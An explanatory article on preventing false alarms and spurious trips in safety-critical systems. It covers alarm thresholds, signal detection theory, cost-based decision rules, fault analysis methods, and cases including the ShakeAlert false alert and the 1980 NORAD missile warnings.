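# Preventing False Alarms and Erroneous Triggers in Automated High-Consequence Systems

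## What a false alarm is and where in the system it can start

A false alarm is a warning or detection of an event that has not occurred. Household smoke detectors produce them, as do missile-warning satellites and radars, the seismometers behind earthquake alerts, hospital bedside monitors and software that matches faces against a list of suspects. Many automated systems also act on what they detect, often before a person could step in. A chemical plant shuts down when the pressure climbs too high, a car brakes for a pedestrian, and a flight computer moves a control surface on an airliner's tail. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses "safety-critical" for systems whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment. Designers of such systems naturally worry most that the system will not act when it should. Warning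 or acting when nothing has happened is a separate problem with its own causes, and some of the usual remedies for missed events make it worse.

A false alarm is a warning of an event that has not occurred, such as a smoke detector sounding because a spider has crawled into its sensing chamber. An erroneous trigger is an automatic action that starts without the condition that should start it, as when a car brakes hard on an empty road. Engineers call it a spurious trip if the action belongs to a protective system, as when a household safety breaker cuts the power although no current is leaking. A nuisance alarm is a true detection that needs no response, such as a smoke detector detecting smoke from burnt toast. A miss is a failure to warn or act when the event has occurred, as when a smoke detector with a dead battery stays silent through a fire.

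Whether an alarm is false or merely a nuisance depends on what it is supposed to report. If burnt toast sets off a detector that reports smoke, the alarm is a nuisance, because there is smoke. If the same detector is wired to the fire station, where its signal means "fire", the alarm is false. Industries define the two terms differently. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, separates them by cause. A false alert comes from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, while a nuisance alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances even though the system is working as designed. Process plants define nuisance alarms more broadly. According to the consultancy E2G's guide *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, the American standard for plant alarms, ANSI/ISA-18.2, also includes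 alarms that sound excessively or fail to clear after the operator has fixed the problem. The NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, adds alarms that normal operations set off. Nuisance alarm rates from a cockpit and a refinery may therefore count different things.

### The chain from sensor to response

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a typical protective function on a pipeline. Three transmitters measure the pressure, a logic solver (the computer that makes the decision) compares the readings with a limit, and two shutdown valves close when the pressure reaches 48 bar. A cockpit warning has much the same structure. The FAA describes a sensor and the condition it senses, processing that includes assigning a level of urgency, and presentation to the crew. With the wiring and the people included, the sequence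 has six parts: sensor, data link, processing, decision rule, message or command, and response.

A false trigger can start at any stage. On a pipeline, a transmitter can drift and read 48 bar when the true pressure is 40. Even if the reading is right, a loose connector or electrical noise can put a spike on the data line. In processing, a program that confuses two units of measurement can compute a high pressure that no transmitter measured. Even when every number is correct, someone can set the limit so close to normal operation that the ordinary surge from a starting pump crosses it. Raising the limit makes the system miss more real events, and how much that matters depends partly on how rare those events are. The command stage can also fail. If an output circuit burns out, the valve loses its signal, and designers commonly make valves close when that happens. In a public warning system,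 an operator can cause a false alarm at this stage by sending a live message instead of a test.

The response is the last stage, and both people and machines can get it wrong. The FAA asks designers to rule out any foreseeable way for a crew to mistake a fire warning for one engine for a warning about another. A crew that made this mistake would shut down a healthy engine even though the alarm was true. When machines respond, one false message can start many erroneous actions. The *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) from Cal OES, the state's emergency office, describes the office's efforts to have businesses and services connect automated protective actions to earthquake alerts, so a false alert there may reach machinery as well as phones.

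False alarms often have several causes. In December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US earthquake early warning system, announced a Nevada earthquake that had not happened. The preliminary analysis in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) points to malfunctioning communications, a faulty seismometer, local noise, incorrect processing of this combination at a processing centre, and software safeguards that did not stop the alert.

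### Fault, failure, failure rate, redundancy

Engineers distinguish faults from failures because most prevention work consists of stopping a fault from causing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the usual definitions. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. In the pipeline example, the worn seal inside a transmitter is the fault, the value of 48 bar in the computer's memory is the error, and the needless closing of the valves is the failure.

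The sequence of fault, error and failure repeats at every level of the system. The wrong reading is a failure of the transmitter, but for the shutdown system as a whole it is only an error, and something downstream may catch it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the output. A fault can also lie dormant until a particular input activates it, so a system can run for years without trouble and then raise a false alarm in circumstances that nobody had tried.

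Avižienis and colleagues also point out that a mechanism that checks for failures can itself fail, either by signaling a failure that has not happened or by missing one that has. An analyst who asks only "what if this stops working?" will find the missed failure and overlook the false signal. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's purpose rather than its written specification. A system can therefore have no broken part and meet every line of its specification, yet still fail because whoever wrote the specification left out a situation or assumed something untrue.

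The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time, which engineers usually state per million hours. Suppose a transmitter produces false high readings at a rate of 5 per million hours, or about one every 23 years. A hundred such transmitters at one site would together produce one every 2,000 hours on average, or about every twelve weeks. If any one of these readings can trip the plant, that is also the plant's spurious trip rate from this cause. A device usually has at least two important failure rates, one for failures that would make it miss a real emergency and one for failures that would make it act when there is no emergency.

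Redundancy means having more parts than the task strictly needs, so that the system still works if one fails. It reduces misses almost by definition, but its effect on false triggers depends on how the parts are arranged. The two valves in Ye's pipeline sit one behind the other, and either can stop the flow in an emergency, so the system can tolerate one stuck valve. But either valve can also stop the flow by closing when it should not, so adding a second identical valve doubles the expected number of spurious closures. Requiring several channels to agree before the system acts can instead reduce false triggers.

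### Safe states, and systems without one

A valve that closes whenever its wire breaks is acceptable on most pipes because a closed valve is a safe state, meaning a condition in which the system can stay without danger. A designer who has a safe state can arrange for faults to push the system towards it, accepting some spurious trips in exchange for fewer misses. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a "safe failure", in the definition Ye quotes, as one that puts the equipment into a safe state by spurious operation, or makes such an operation more likely. The name is slightly misleading, since "safe" refers only to the direction of the failure. The shutdown may still be expensive, and the restart has its own dangers.

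An airliner in cruise cannot stop to make itself safe. A false nose-down command moves it towards the ground. Disconnecting the system responsible may well be right, but two surprised pilots must then work out what has happened while flying by hand. Cars fall somewhere in between, because standing still is safe in a driveway but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. The same erroneous braking can therefore be trivial or fatal, depending on the traffic behind.

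A false report of missile attack is even harder to handle. The plant operator can treat every alarm as real, shut down, and investigate afterwards, but a country can't launch missiles and then check whether the report was true. Waiting is the right response if the report is false, but a military planner who fears losing his forces on the ground will consider it dangerous if the report is true. Officers may have only minutes to tell which it is. Switching off a doubtful warning system doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the country unable to detect a real attack.

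Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if, to an acceptable extent, all its failures are minor, meaning that the harm from each is about as large as the benefit of correct service. Catastrophic failures do harm that is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit. A plant shutdown system can often be fail-safe in this sense. The designer of a flight control or missile warning system usually cannot make all failures minor by choosing which way the system fails, and so has to make both false triggers and misses rare.

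### What false alarms cost

Some false alarms do harm directly. A car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, a patient is treated for a condition he does not have, or the police arrest the wrong man. More often the immediate effect is lost service, as when a plant shuts down or a flight turns back. Ye lists lost production among the reasons to limit spurious trips, and adds that people must investigate each trip and restart the process, which creates new opportunities for error. A false trigger that ends in a safe state can therefore still lead to an accident later.

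The third consequence develops slowly and is probably the one outsiders underestimate most. Operators stop trusting a protection that keeps tripping for no reason, so they bypass it, sometimes for a shift and sometimes, as Ye warns, permanently. While bypassed, the protection misses everything. Warnings also lose their value when they are often false, even if nobody turns them off. The FAA cautions that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to a crew's workload and reduce its confidence, so the crew may ignore a real alert. Inattention to frequent "nuisance alarms" in nuclear control rooms is one of the past problems that prompted the IEC's international standard *Nuclear power plants Main control room Alarm functions and presentation* (2004).

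The US rule on cockpit alerts, which FAA (2022) reproduces, requires serious alerts to reach the crew through at least two senses, and a false alert is as intrusive as a true one. The rule therefore requires manufacturers to prevent unnecessary alerts and to give pilots a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert when a failure of the alerting function causes it and the noise interferes with flying safely. This is also a bypass, but engineers have designed it and regulators have examined it in advance, which makes it much better than an improvised one such as tape over a buzzer.

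### Errors with nothing broken

An AI component is a part of the system whose behaviour was learned from data, such as a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images or a language model that reads incident reports. Engineers train a neural network by running a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's errors on a set of examples are small. These errors rarely reach zero, as the National Academies explain, and even zero errors on the examples would not guarantee a correct output on a new input. Learned models are also unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and existing methods have difficulty recognising such inputs.

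Suppose a car's detector mistakes the shadow of a road sign for a person, and the car brakes. A technician finds that the camera is clean, the computer works, and the program is identical to the one installed at the factory. The episode fits the FAA's two categories badly, because no component failed and yet there was no pedestrian. Under a definition based on the event itself, the detection was clearly a false alarm and the braking an erroneous trigger.

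Conventional equipment can also give wrong results while working as designed. A healthy seismometer in a city will pick up local noise. For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that operate as intended but encounter situations they cannot handle. An engineer can read a conventional rule, see why the noise satisfied it and change the rule. But according to the National Academies, nobody can yet inspect a large neural network this way to find the gaps in what it has learned. An AI component's error rate also depends as much on its surroundings as on the component itself. Wear and corrosion change a valve's failure rate gradually, whereas the first snowfall of the winter can change a pedestrian detector's error rate overnight.

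The error rates also differ widely. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems may have to meet. The comparison is loose because one figure is a share of pictures and the other describes a whole subsystem. Still, a detector that examined ten images a second and misjudged 5 percent of them would make 1,800 errors an hour. Many of those errors would repeat one another, but the rest of the system would have to keep most of them from reaching the brakes. The committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, so the designer has to build a dependable system around a component that is often wrong.

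Engineers usually start with the rate of false alarms that the system's owners and the public can tolerate. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, requires a maximum spurious trip rate for every protective function, although Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore the requirement. Engineers then trace the faults that could push the system above that rate, decide how many sensors must agree, write software that rejects bad data, and design the controls and alarm displays. If the system has an AI component, they set its threshold and add monitors around it. They also decide what a person must confirm before the system acts. Finally, they have to demonstrate that the system meets the rate and keep the rate low in service.

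## Setting the tolerable false-alarm rate and the alarm threshold

A plant's owner can specify how often the plant may shut down unnecessarily, and a government can specify how many false missile warnings it will tolerate, perhaps one in ten years. An engineer then has to convert that rate into a threshold for something the system measures, such as pressure or the strength of a radar echo. The same threshold determines how many real events the system misses. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted, describes how the two error rates are related.

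### Overlapping evidence and the ROC curve

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with a test for glaucoma, a disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In the example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 units and above will miss the diseased eyes below 30 and wrongly diagnose the healthy ones above it.

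The hit rate is the share of real events that set off the alarm, here the share of diseased eyes that measure 30 or above. The theory's "false-alarm rate" is the share of non-events that set it off, here the share of healthy eyes that measure 30 or above. "False-alarm probability" is a safer name, because people also use "rate" for the number of false alarms per year.

If the doctor lowers her threshold to 20, she catches more diseased eyes but also misdiagnoses more healthy ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm probability for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system never gives an alarm, to the top right, where it always does. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve. In a mammogram example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who orders further tests when the probability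 of cancer is at least 5 percent finds 80 of every 100 cancers, but also orders tests for 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2 percent, she finds 95 of the cancers and orders tests for 50 of the healthy women.

Better evidence reduces the overlap and raises the whole curve, which changing the threshold cannot do. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm probability of 20 percent, their hit rate rose from 67 to 80 percent. They could instead have kept the old hit rate and cut the false-alarm probability from 20 to 8 percent.

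The overlap rarely disappears, though. CREATE (2022), a report from a University of Southern California research centre, points out that any algorithm that selects air passengers for extra screening will score some harmless people higher than some dangerous ones, however accurate it is. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold.

Organisations that let individuals choose the alarm threshold get very inconsistent results. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks. The 121 technicians who used ultrasound had false-alarm probabilities ranging from zero to almost one. Their skill varied, but Swets and colleagues interpreted the data as showing that nobody was controlling the thresholds.

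### The share of alarms that are true

The hit rate and the false-alarm probability describe the detector. Whoever receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true, and that also depends on the base rate. Call the base rate *b*, the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm probability *f*. In *N* decisions the event is present *N* × *b* times, and the system detects *N* × *b* × *h* of these. It is absent *N* × (1 − *b*) times, which produces *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* false alarms. The positive predictive value is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

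PPV = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. When the event is rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, and even a tiny *f* can exceed the product of *b* and *h*.

A missile-warning system that decides every 10 seconds whether an attack is under way makes about 3.16 million decisions a year. If the false-alarm probability is one in a million per decision, the system produces about 3.2 false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once a century and the system always detects it, there are 0.01 true alarms a year, so only about 0.3 percent of alarms (0.01 / 3.17) are true.

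An engineer can work backwards from a tolerable false-alarm rate to a target for each decision. One false alarm in ten years is 0.1 a year, and dividing by 3.16 million decisions a year gives a probability of about 3.2 in 100 million per decision. With one real attack a century, there would still be ten false alarms for each true one, so only 9 percent of alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the system could raise only one false alarm a century, or about 3.2 in a billion per decision.

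A stricter threshold misses more attacks, and how many more depends on how well the evidence separates attacks from normal conditions. Suppose the readings with and without an attack follow bell curves of the same width, with centres 7.1 standard deviations apart. A threshold with a false-alarm probability of one in a million then detects 99 percent of attacks. Raising the threshold to cut that probability to 3.2 in 100 million lowers the detection rate to about 95 percent, which may be worthwhile. However, these figures depend on the far ends of the curves, where engineers have the fewest observations, and real noise often produces more extreme readings than a bell curve would.

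The yearly average of 3.2 false decisions holds whether or not the decisions are independent, but independence affects how the errors are spread over time. If the decisions are independent, false alarms occur singly and at random, and a system that averages one in ten years has a 26 percent chance of two or more in a given decade. In practice, the causes of false alarms tend to persist. If every fault lasted ten minutes and produced 60 false decisions in a row, the same 3.2 false decisions a year would arrive as one ten-minute episode about every 19 years. The officers would face far fewer alarms, but each would be more convincing because it kept repeating.

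Assuming that errors are independent becomes dangerous when designers use repetition as confirmation. Suppose the system gives an alarm only after two positive decisions in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of two consecutive false positives would be one in a trillion, and a false alarm would occur about once in 300,000 years. If a false positive instead has a 50% chance of repeating ten seconds later, the system will give a false alarm about every 15 months.

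Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), did the same calculation for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Treating ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms are true. If the software detects only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of the alarms are still true. But if the false-alarm probability rises to 1 in 1,000, only 2 percent of the alarms are true even with perfect detection. False alarms are therefore the limiting factor in such a system's usefulness. Several of the detectors in the tests Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm probabilities ten to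 a thousand times higher than he thought necessary.

Axelsson admitted that he chose a unit of ten records for convenience, but the choice affects the number of false alarms. At a million records a day, a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day if the software evaluates blocks of ten records, and ten a day if it evaluates each record separately. A false-alarm probability is therefore of little use in a specification that doesn't also state how often the system makes a decision.

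Aviation security is a more extreme case. Swets and colleagues describe a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that would catch 95 percent of bombs and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless bags. They cite an estimate that it would produce about 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found. By Bayes' rule, that estimate assumes roughly one bomb in 95 million bags.

### The cost rule

A low share of true alarms does not make a system useless. People sensibly leave a building for a fire alarm that is usually false, because leaving is cheap and burning is not. Decision theory makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that the event is happening, given the evidence, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Giving an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice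 when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should sound the alarm whenever the probability of a real event exceeds 1 percent. That threshold rises to 50 percent if the two errors are equally harmful.

Swets and colleagues recommend a formula that applies the same rule to the raw evidence. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a reading is when the event is present than when it is absent. If correct decisions carry no penalty, the best threshold is where this ratio equals (1 − *b*) / *b* × C_FA / C_miss. The rarer the event, the stronger the evidence has to be. When Swets and colleagues wrote, commercial weather forecasters had used the formula for more than 25 years, but the researchers found few other fields that did.

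Earthquake warning is a good test of the rule because acting costs money even when the alarm is correct. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a printing company whose presses will jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage. Stopping them in time costs $200, whether or not the shaking comes. In such cases, a miss costs only the difference between the two amounts compared with acting, and the rule simplifies to acting when *p* exceeds the cost of the action divided by the cost of the damage, which is 20 percent for the printing company.

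Minson and colleagues then simulated 10 million earthquakes and an ideal warning system that knows the size and position of each one immediately. Even this system makes mistakes, because actual shaking typically differs from the best forecast by a factor of up to two. They took a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates by more than a fifth of gravity, and counted an alert as false if the shaking stayed below that level, even though an earthquake had occurred. With *r* for the cost of damage divided by the cost of acting, their formula for the share of preventable losses that the system saves comes down to:

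saving = hit rate × (1 − 1 / (*r* × PPV))

The table combines their results with this formula. The 84 percent in the last row comes from working the formula backwards from the saving they report.

| User acts when the probability of damaging shaking exceeds | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Saving if damage costs 100 times the action | Saving if damage costs twice the action |
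|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | −49% |
| 5% | about 84% | 79% | 80% | −116% |

A user with cheap precautions does best with the lowest threshold in the table, even though four in five of its alerts are false. The cost rule would set the threshold lower still, at 1 percent. A user whose precautions cost half as much as the damage would lose heavily by acting on the same alerts, so one public threshold cannot suit both. Minson and colleagues contrast people who can shelter under a desk for a few seconds with nuclear power plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

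#### When people dispute the costs

In most high-consequence systems, people disagree about how to weigh the costs of errors. Swets and colleagues report a survey of medical directors at AIDS counselling and testing centres. A quarter of them would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15 percent, while half would wait for a probability of at least 95 percent. Under the cost rule, the first group acts as if staying silent with an infected patient were almost six times as bad as frightening a healthy one. The second group acts as if frightening a healthy patient were 19 times as bad as staying silent with an infected one. These cost ratios differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and no measurement of the test could resolve the disagreement.

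The rule still helps here because it turns an argument about thresholds into one about the relative harm of misses and false alarms, and sometimes that disagreement doesn't affect the decision. In the missile example, 0.3 percent of alarms are true, so responding to one is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 315 times as harmful as a false alarm. Almost anyone would accept that ratio if the response is to wake an officer and check other sensors. If the response is to launch missiles, a false alarm could itself start a nuclear war, and it is hard to see how a miss could be 315 times worse. A designer can therefore set a low threshold for checking and a very high one for launching, which is irreversible. Swets and colleagues likewise suggest several thresholds when the available actions increase in severity.

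The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which is doubtful. The twentieth in a month probably does more harm than the first, because people respond less and less. Officials considering cockpit warnings have asked whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. If the harm from each false alarm grows as they accumulate, the best threshold is higher than a calculation that treats each alarm in isolation would suggest.

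#### When nobody knows the base rate

Even people who agree on costs need information about base rates to set the threshold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue this from signal detection theory, as part of a long debate among philosophers of science about whether social values should influence how much evidence scientists demand.

The best threshold for an HIV blood test depends heavily on how common infection is among the people tested. Manufacturers chose the original thresholds for screening donated blood and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, if the harm from each kind of error is the same in both groups, the best threshold on the likelihood ratio is about 3,000 for the donors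 and nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. A reading that justifies a positive result at the clinic would therefore be far too weak to justify one for a donor.

People can count infections, but nobody has a usable frequency for nuclear attacks, and their probability must change between a quiet year and a crisis. If the missile-warning system gives one false alarm in ten years, 9 percent of its alarms are true if attacks come once a century, but only 1 percent if they come once in a thousand years. An engineer can try a range of base rates to see whether the decision changes, and it often will.

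The usual solution is to fix the tolerable false-alarm probability and then make the hit rate as high as possible. Swets and colleagues list this as a reasonable goal when people can name the highest acceptable value. It is practical for rare events because nearly all decisions are made when no event is occurring, so the number of false alarms a year hardly depends on the base rate. The owners can therefore specify a tolerable number without agreeing on how likely an attack is. They are still weighing false alarms against misses, though less openly, because a stricter limit means more misses.

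### Waiting for better evidence

Waiting for more readings can improve the evidence. Averaging four independent readings halves the random noise, which doubles the separation between the two curves in units of noise. But in a system that takes a reading every 10 seconds, the fourth arrives 30 seconds after the first. That delay may be acceptable in a refinery where pressure changes slowly, but it is usually too long for an earthquake warning.

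Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) explain in *The limits of earthquake early warning* why the problem is particularly severe for earthquakes. Strong shaking can be expected only from an earthquake that is very close or has grown very large, and growing takes time. A user who wants alerts only for strong shaking must wait until the earthquake is big enough to cause it, and by then the waves may have arrived. Minson and colleagues found that users who accept alerts for weaker shaking get longer, more reliable warnings, but they also get alerts for many earthquakes that never become dangerous.

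The earthquakes of February 2023 in Türkiye allowed a more realistic test. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, replayed the recordings through EPIC, one of the programs behind the US ShakeAlert system. For the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, EPIC would have issued its first alert 4.6 seconds after the earthquake began, with an estimated magnitude of 5.6. Its estimate peaked at 6.7, still far too low, at 12.6 seconds. In the eight seconds between those estimates, damaging waves moving at about 3.5 kilometres a second would have spread nearly 30 kilometres further.

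A person's warning time is the arrival time of these waves minus the time taken to issue and deliver the alert. Marcou and colleagues estimated the delivery delay from real phone alerts in the western United States. They found that places with strong shaking could have had up to 20 seconds of warning if the system had alerted people even when it forecast only weak or light shaking. The low threshold also compensated for EPIC's underestimate of the magnitude. For these earthquakes, it would have been reasonable to accept more false alerts elsewhere.

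Waiting is more attractive when events develop slowly or leave further traces. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same low base rate as Axelsson. Acting on every signal is expensive because most signals are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless, so the paper analyses policies with a waiting time. Waiting stops being useful when the harm from further delay outweighs the value of the extra evidence.

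### Putting the rate into the specification

Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511 requires a process plant's safety specification to state the maximum spurious trip rate for each function. That rate should appear beside the required probability of failure on demand, so that a designer cannot meet one requirement by sacrificing the other.

Ye gives several reasons why engineers neglect this requirement. Their main task is to show that a function reaches its safety integrity level, the standard's grade of reliability in an emergency. For most functions, that level depends on the probability of failure on demand. The standards call the failures that cause spurious trips "safe failures", which makes them look like a production problem. The standards also provide formulas for the probability of failure on demand but none for the spurious trip rate, and little other literature fills the gap.

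Buyers of cockpit warning systems have made a similar mistake, even though the formulas were available. Swets and colleagues found in 2000 that buyers commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. A manufacturer can always meet such a specification by lowering the alarm threshold.

A usable requirement comes from dividing the whole site's tolerable false-alarm rate among its functions. If a plant has 200 safety functions and its owner will accept one spurious shutdown every two years, an equal split allows each function one spurious trip in 400 years, or about 0.29 per million hours. This allowance has to cover trips caused by limits set too close to normal operation as well as those caused by equipment failures, although Ye's calculation counts only the failures. A single transmitter that gives five false high readings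 per million hours, and can trip the plant by itself, would cause spurious trips at more than 17 times its function's allowed rate.

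## Tracing which faults could set off a false alarm

Once a safety function has a limit on spurious trips, an engineer has to find the faults that could cause them. There are three main methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a broken part and works forward to the consequences. Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the commands a system can give and looks for circumstances in which each would be dangerous. All three can find ways a system might act when it shouldn't, but analysts often use them only to find ways it might fail to act when it should.

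### Working forward from a broken part

The US military published a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and its core has changed little. The analyst lists every part, writes down each way it can fail, and follows the effect of each failure up to the whole system. An analysis that covers false alarms needs two columns for effects, one for emergencies and one for normal operation. The table does this for a simple pipeline with a single pressure transmitter, a normal pressure of 40 bar, and valves that should close at 48 bar.

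| How the transmitter fails | Effect if the pressure really rises | Effect if the pressure is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sticks at 40 bar | Valves stay open (a miss) | None, so nobody notices |
| Reading drifts upwards | Valves close early | Valves close when the reading reaches 48 bar (a spurious trip) |
| Reading drifts downwards | Valves close late or not at all | None until the next calibration |
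| Wire breaks, and the program treats a lost signal as high pressure | Valves have already closed | Valves close at once (a spurious trip) |
| Wire breaks, and the program treats a lost signal as zero | Valves stay open (a miss) | None, unless someone notices the zero |

An analyst who cared only about misses would fill in only the middle column and record upward drift as harmless. The broken wire needs two rows because its effect depends on a programming choice, so a list of hardware alone is not enough.

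The part's contribution to the spurious trip rate is the sum of the failure rates in the rows that end in a spurious trip. If upward drift occurs three times per million hours and broken wires twice, the total is five per million hours. This rate exceeded the allowance in the 200-function plant by a factor of 17, and the analyst can now see from the rows which failure to work on first.

FMEA's main weakness is that it covers failures one at a time. A system with 1,000 parts and three failure modes each needs 3,000 rows, which is tedious but possible. Covering every pair of failures would take about 4.5 million rows. The method is also poorly suited to accidents in which every part works.

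### The faults behind false readings

The worksheet depends on a good list of failure modes, and "sensor fails" is too vague to be useful. A stuck sensor, for example, may have no effect until the system reaches a state where the false value matters. In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam with a radio altimeter that read −8 feet while the aircraft was still almost 2,000 feet up. The Dutch Safety Board found that the automatic throttle, which used this altimeter, went into its landing mode and cut the engines to idle. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died.

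Drift is harder to spot because no single reading looks wrong. Worn electronics are also hard to diagnose because they often fail intermittently. A cracked solder joint may open when the equipment warms up and close again when it cools, so a technician who takes the suspect part to a test bench finds that it works.

Data links pick up electrical noise, and engineers usually protect them with a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates. If the two numbers differ, the receiver discards the message. But the checksum can reveal only errors introduced between the two calculations. If a faulty computer changes a 0 to a 2 before the sender calculates the checksum, the numbers will match and the receiver will accept the wrong message.

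Radiation can corrupt data without damaging the hardware. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre, explains that a high-energy particle passing through a circuit can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit the particle hits. In an eight-bit memory cell, the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 4, but flipping the first gives 133, or −123 if the program uses that bit for the sign.

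Such flips are rare in any one device but fairly common across a fleet. According to SIDC, experts estimated that aircraft memory could have around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours, and a thousand such computers would have one a minute, though most of the errors would be in data that was not in use.

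A post titled *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, lists the defences that avionics guidance suggests. The simplest is a parity bit, which reveals one flipped bit but not two in the same word. This limitation matters because small errors can accumulate, as the University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026) warns. A Hamming code adds enough extra bits to find and correct a single flipped bit, and a program can also keep three copies of a value and use the majority result. These defences protect only the data a programmer has thought to cover.

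### Working back from the false alarm

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile, where inadvertent launch was a concern. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and writes its immediate causes underneath, then the causes of those, down to faults with known rates. Causes join at an OR gate if any one is enough, and at an AND gate if all must be present. A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that produces the top event but would not if any one of them were removed.

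A fault tree includes only faults that can contribute to its top event. A tree for "valves fail to close in an emergency" will not contain a transmitter that reads too high, because that fault helps the valves to close. Tracing the causes of a false trigger requires a separate tree with the false trigger as its top event.

The causes of the false missile warnings of June 1980 are unusually well documented. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, regularly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by auditors for the US Congress, explains that these were missile warning messages with the number of attacking missiles left blank. The blanks usually held zeros, but on 3 June a faulty component in a communications computer began writing other digits into them.

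*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, describes how some of the zeros became twos, so that the messages reported first two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, sent crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off further action. Three days later, while NORAD was running its computers to find the cause, the same fault produced another false warning, and the bomber crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines.

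The top event of the fault tree is "command posts receive a report of attacking missiles when there are none". An AND gate connects it to three conditions, so it occurs only if all three hold.

| Condition | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| A faulty component writes digits into the missile count | The line tests arrive with zeros, as on any other day |
| The line tests have the format of real warnings | The digits arrive in a message that has no missile count, and look like a garbled test |
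| Nothing compares the outgoing message with the data that went into it | The check finds missiles that no sensor reported and stops the message |

Removing any one of the three conditions stops the alert, so together they form a single minimal cut set. Only the first, the component failure, was a matter of chance. The message format and the missing check were permanent features of the design, so each had a probability of 1, and a false attack report was as likely as the component failure. The probabilities of independent causes multiply at an AND gate, so if all three conditions had been independent, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the top event would have had a probability of one in a billion.

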